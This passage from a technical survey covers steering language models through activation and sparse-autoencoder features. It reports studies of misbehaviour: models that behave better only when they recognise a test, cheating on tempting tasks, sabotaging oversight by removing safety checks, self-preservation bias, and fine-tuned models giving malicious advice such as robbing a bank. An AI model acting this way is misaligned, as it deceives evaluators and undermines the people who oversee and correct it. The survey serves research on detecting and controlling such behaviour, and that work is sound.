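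The losses also varied greatly between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Prompting for the same behaviours did not cause such losses, so Sprejer and colleagues attribute them to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours themselves.

The experiments used only the tool's default strength. Since the useful range differs between features and concepts, a weaker setting might have kept much of the behaviour with fewer side effects. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect broken text, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong. The study is good evidence against using these defaults, but it doesn't establish the best trade-off feature steering can achieve.

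### Steering only when a detector fires

If an edit harms safe requests, one solution is not to apply it to them. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one vector to detect harmful requests and another to produce refusals. Neither came from an SAE. The method works as follows:

1. Average the activations over each of 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and use principal component analysis to find the direction that best separates the two groups. This is the condition vector $c$.
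2. Find the refusal vector $v$ in the same way, using ordinary instructions followed by the beginning of either a refusal or a helpful answer.
3. Search for the layer and threshold at which $c$ best separates the training prompts.
4. Check each new prompt once. If it meets the condition, add $v$ while the model writes its answer. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

In a formula, the edit is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h, \operatorname{proj}_c h),$$

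where $\operatorname{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $c$. The switch $f(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If $h = (3,4)$ and $c = (1,0)$, that part is $(3,0)$ and $s$ is $3/5 = 0.6$, so a threshold of 0.5 turns the steering on. In some layers, harmful prompts have the lower values of $s$, and the comparison has to be reversed.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the refusal rates for four of them.

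| Model | Harmful: no steering | Always | Conditional | Harmless: no steering | Always | Conditional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Applying the vector to every prompt made most of the models refuse nearly all of them. The same vector seemed highly selective when it was applied only to prompts that the detector flagged as harmful. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Safe questions that sound dangerous would have been a harder test for the detector.

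O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test with their SAE feature, clamping it to 12 only when a separate language model classified the prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 then refused 85.9% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts and 9.1% of its safe ones. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts barely changed, at 22.0%, and the MMLU score recovered to 66.2%.

### The detector sets the limit

Let $t$ be the share of a group of prompts on which the detector fires. Let $r_{\text{on}}$ and $r_{\text{off}}$ be the refusal rates with and without steering. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, the refusal rate for the group is

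$$R = t\,r_{\text{on}} + (1-t)\,r_{\text{off}} .$$

For Hermes 2 Pro, this implies that the detector fired on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones. Even a perfect refusal vector, with $r_{\text{on}} = 100\%$, would have raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts only from 83% to 85%, so further improvement would have to come from the detector. The same calculation implies that the classifier in O'Brien's experiment fired on about 73% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts and 5% of its safe ones.

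A program with a good classifier could skip steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flags a request. With steering, though, the model can still answer some of the safe requests that the classifier flags by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain.

The detector also limits how finely a model can separate requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for five topics and tried to make a model answer requests on one topic while refusing all others. This generally worked better the more a topic differed in meaning from the others. For example, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Adding training examples soon stopped helping, which they attribute to how well the model represents the topic.

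A dictionary of learned features can be used to detect harmful prompts as well as to steer the model. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the feature codes of harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless and general ones, and kept the features with the largest differences. The detector flags a prompt when its average code points in a direction similar enough to the resulting vector. For each flagged prompt, REINS suppresses features that support a harmful answer to it and strengthens features for refusing.

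They tested the method on Qwen3.5 4B, using harmful requests that are hard to recognise.

| Edit | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken text | MMLU-Pro | Unintended changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| O'Brien's method | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS, always on | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with the detector | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

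Clear refusals became slightly rarer under O'Brien's method, so the drop in harmful answers came mostly from broken text. The method relies on existing refusal behaviour, which may have put it at a disadvantage on this model, which had no chat training. With the detector, REINS kept almost all its benefit and barely reduced the model's general ability. A detector can easily leave exam questions unsteered, but refusals also stayed close to the unsteered level on safe prompts that Ding and colleagues had made by removing the harmful aim from harmful prompts.

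These results show that the dictionary encodes at least part of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Clamping a refusal feature fails to use that difference. *AlphaSteer* (2025) builds it into the edit, which is nearly zero for harmless prompts and points towards refusal for harmful ones.

### Three standards of specificity

An edit is specific if it changes only what it was meant to change. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide this into three standards. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, so a model edited to refuse harmful requests still answers safe ones. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

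The table sorts the results by these standards, using changes in percentage points from the unsteered model. For the refusal edits, the last two columns show the increase in refusals of safe requests.

| Edit | General: MMLU | Control: familiar prompts | Robust: XSTest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal feature clamped to 12 | −33 | +62 | +24 |
| The same clamp with a classifier | −3 | +3 | +0.4 |
| Auto Steer, 8B and 70B | −18 and −12 | – | – |
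| Lee's conditional steering, seven models | – | +0.2 to +6.6 | – |

Goyal and Daumé showed that a method can meet one standard and fail another when they tested the opposite task, reducing refusals of safe requests in four chat models. They used difference-in-means vectors and other vectors made without an SAE, partly because SAE features had steered less well in AxBench. Compliance with safe requests that sound harmful rose by 4 to 32 points. MMLU scores changed by at most 8 points, except that one method lowered one model's score by 29. On ordinary harmful requests, the safety score never fell by more than 10 points.

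All of these edits, including those designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Most of the edits would still pass the usual tests. Testing whether an edit still works on new prompts would not have revealed the vulnerability, because the edits changed behaviour they were meant to leave alone.

Suppressing a feature has a related weakness. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, showed that a behaviour can return through the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain, even while the feature is clamped. Adversarial testing is also still necessary when a prompt classifier decides which requests to steer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these classifiers too, and a request that the classifier misses isn't steered at all.

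## Steering a model's overall character through persona features

A persona is a consistent character whose traits show in almost everything a model writes. Some of the clearest successes in steering with single features have been changes to a model's persona, including making a well-behaved model malicious and undoing the change.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and used an SAE to look for its cause.

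The training data consisted of 6,000 synthetic questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, it recommended robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers had a similar effect.

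The SAE had 2.1 million features and came from the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training. Wang's team selected features in four steps:

1. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and keep the 1,000 features whose average strength increased most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. Keep the 40 features that cause the most misalignment.
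3. Try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of these, and choose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly, and subtract them from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment falls.

This procedure chooses features by what they do to the output, not by their labels.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When asked for one wish, it named unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, again with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

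The feature was also useful without steering, since the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Ordinary fine-tuning could also repair the model. After just 35 further training steps on correct code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. With correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. Since fine-tuning fixes the problem so easily, the feature may be mainly useful for finding it.

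### Four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models. For each model, they compared a version fine-tuned on good advice about medicine, law or security with a version fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice about the same subject. This comparison removes changes that come merely from training on the subject, which would remain if each version were compared with the original model.

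They then chose about 30 candidate features per model, based on the labels of the features whose activity had changed most. As a control, they picked 50 random features from the same pool in each model. This control is stricter than using random directions, because the activity of these features had also changed during the harmful training.

Each test used eight questions, with 30 answers per question. An answer counted as misaligned if a language model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The averages in the table use each feature's best steering strength, with at most 10% of answers rated below 50 for coherence.

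| Model | Highest misalignment after harmful fine-tuning | Average with selected features | Average with random features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | – | – |

The averages for selected features are low because only a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment. Some of those had large effects. In Gemma 3, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62.1% of answers misaligned, well above the highest rate from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, three features each made more than 30% of answers misaligned.

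Steering could also reverse the misalignment. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 brought it close to 1% in all three fields. Strengthening features that the harmful training had weakened worked about as well.

The feature that caused the most misalignment was not always the best one to suppress. Suppressing the top features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair the models across fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a feature causes misalignment in the same way as the training did. The size of the change in a feature's activity also did not predict how well it would steer, so researchers still have to test each candidate.

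The 10% limit rules out text that is mostly broken, but it doesn't measure knowledge or reasoning. Raj found losses in steered models whose answers were still fluent, and the same could happen here.

### Building a vector from a description

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) derives a vector from a description of a trait, such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "prone to making things up", without an SAE. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposite instructions and a set of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations for the two sets of answers.

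Subtracting the vector from a model after fine-tuning reduced the unwanted trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's MMLU scores. Chen and colleagues therefore tried preventive steering, which *adds* the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This limited how much of the trait the model acquired and lowered its MMLU scores less.

Adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait, and an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why. When they steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, its prediction loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on incorrect advice therefore favours a shift towards that persona. If a vector already supplies the shift, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

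### Why one direction can be enough

A small example shows why averaging suits a trait that appears in many contexts. Suppose that evil answers differ from ordinary ones by $(1, 0.5)$ on questions about money and by $(1, -0.5)$ on questions about politics. The average difference is $(1, 0)$, which keeps what the two cases share and drops what is specific to each. The model can still infer the specifics from the question, such as suggesting a bank robbery when asked about money or a dictatorship when asked about politics.

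There is some evidence for such a shared direction. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues made an aligned model misaligned by adding a single difference-in-means vector, and made many different misaligned models more aligned by removing the same direction. Steering of this kind can therefore succeed without SAEs.

Persona features also suit an edit that applies at every token, because a tone should persist throughout an answer, whereas a word like "hooray" should appear once. Many of the ten features that Wang's team selected represent properties of a long passage, such as sarcasm, and the individual words that activate them often have no obvious connection to the features' labels.

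The scoring also counts many kinds of misaligned answer. When the model is asked for a wish, for example, it can give a misaligned answer about money, power or revenge. Steering only has to make the model malicious in *some* way, which is much easier than making it produce the specific words at SteerEval's finest level, where most steering vectors failed.

### Villains, sarcasm and malice

The toxic persona feature doesn't seem to separate writing a villain from behaving like one, a distinction a novelist might want a model to keep. The feature is active when a villain speaks in a text, and adding it makes the assistant itself speak like a villain. It also distinguishes prompts that tell a model to play a rule-breaking character from other attempts to bypass its safety training, with a score of 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

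Another feature found by Wang and colleagues was active on descriptions of crimes. Among the features they tested, it was the most effective at making GPT-4o sabotage oversight, for example by removing safety checks to make a program faster.

A model may separate depictions of harmful behavior from behaving harmfully better than the feature does. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and what they call "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did. The difference may lie in the format or in the machine-written style. Neither the subject of a text nor how strongly it activates the feature is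 enough to predict whether fine-tuning on it will cause misalignment.

These experiments do not show whether suppressing the toxic persona would spoil a villain's dialogue in a novel. The main test uses requests for the assistant's advice, opinions or wishes. Researchers could test this directly by subtracting the feature while asking for a villain's monologue, then checking whether the monologue was still menacing and whether the assistant's own advice was safe.

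The evidence on sarcasm and malice is better. Several of the ten GPT-4o features concern sarcasm, and their directions are more similar to one another than random directions are, but not identical. Wang and colleagues steered with the features and scored the answers for different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on the share of absurd or satirical answers.

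The features can therefore change the mixture of bad behaviour, which is finer control than making a model better or worse overall. But the main misalignment score can't show whether they separate a malicious joke from real malice, because the judge is told to count a harmful answer as harmful even if the model seems to be joking. In a test of deception, the features separated different kinds of bad behaviour only partly. A feature for characters lying to each other made GPT-4o more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, but it also increased oversight sabotage and invented facts.

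No single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave satirical answers more often than models trained on subtly bad advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active. A model's new character is probably a mixture of several features, even when one of them is enough to make it misaligned.

### Damping a model's awareness of tests

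A safety test is of limited use if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers can try to correct for this by finding directions that represent being evaluated, suppressing them and repeating the test. The results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, using both SAE features and vectors made from contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering made Claude less likely to mention that it was being tested and sometimes increased its misaligned answers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports an increase from 0% to 8%.

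That increase doesn't prove that awareness of the test had been hiding misbehaviour, because a strong edit might weaken safety training in other ways. The natural check is to repeat the test with control vectors of the same size, such as random directions. If these raised misalignment to 5%, only 3 of the 8 points would be specific to the awareness vector, and if they raised it to 8%, there would be no evidence that awareness had an effect.

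The effects were also modest in a later model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these representations made that model somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second explanation is right, steering would remove a safeguard that also works in real conversations. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be difficult to test which explanation is right.

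Experiments on open models give further reasons for caution:

- In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, a 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20b, steering with directions for sycophancy increased awareness of tests about as much as steering with directions for scheming. An effect on awareness therefore doesn't show which trait a vector represents.
- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-Thinking showed self-preservation bias 33.2% of the time without steering. The rate fell whether the steering was meant to suppress awareness or increase it, to 22.4% in one case and 27.0% in the other. If awareness had been hiding the bias, suppressing it should have raised the rate. The model's results varied a lot, though, so the two decreases may be partly noise.

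The method works better in a case where researchers know the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, mainly when it was being evaluated. Steering made it behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before this training, so finding it did not require examples of the trained behaviour.

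*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar test, with a model whose output contains a marker that depends on whether it seems to be under evaluation. Telling the model in its prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, while steering vectors changed it less. In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour, which may make it easier to control than one that arises in ordinary training.

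A system card has also described steering as a safeguard for a released model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic planned to alter some requests and steer the model, without telling users, to avoid helping them develop frontier models. Users who noticed a side effect would have had no way to know its cause. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and the system now visibly passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

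More recent system cards give growing evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, but less evidence of how this affects their behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the company mainly read the representations instead of changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the tool its investigators used, which translates activations into sentences. In one long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, the tool's output described a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading and the model behaved well.

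The same investigation found cases where the model's activations suggested that it recognised a fake environment, yet it complied with a request it should have refused. A model can therefore behave badly even when it is aware of a test, so suppressing that awareness may not always make it look worse.

By November, evaluation awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

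The effect of evaluation awareness can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another user, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from one task, and it comes from prompting, not steering. A good test of steering would be to keep the line in the prompt, suppress the awareness representation and see whether cheating rises back towards 34%, while control vectors of the same size leave it near 7%.
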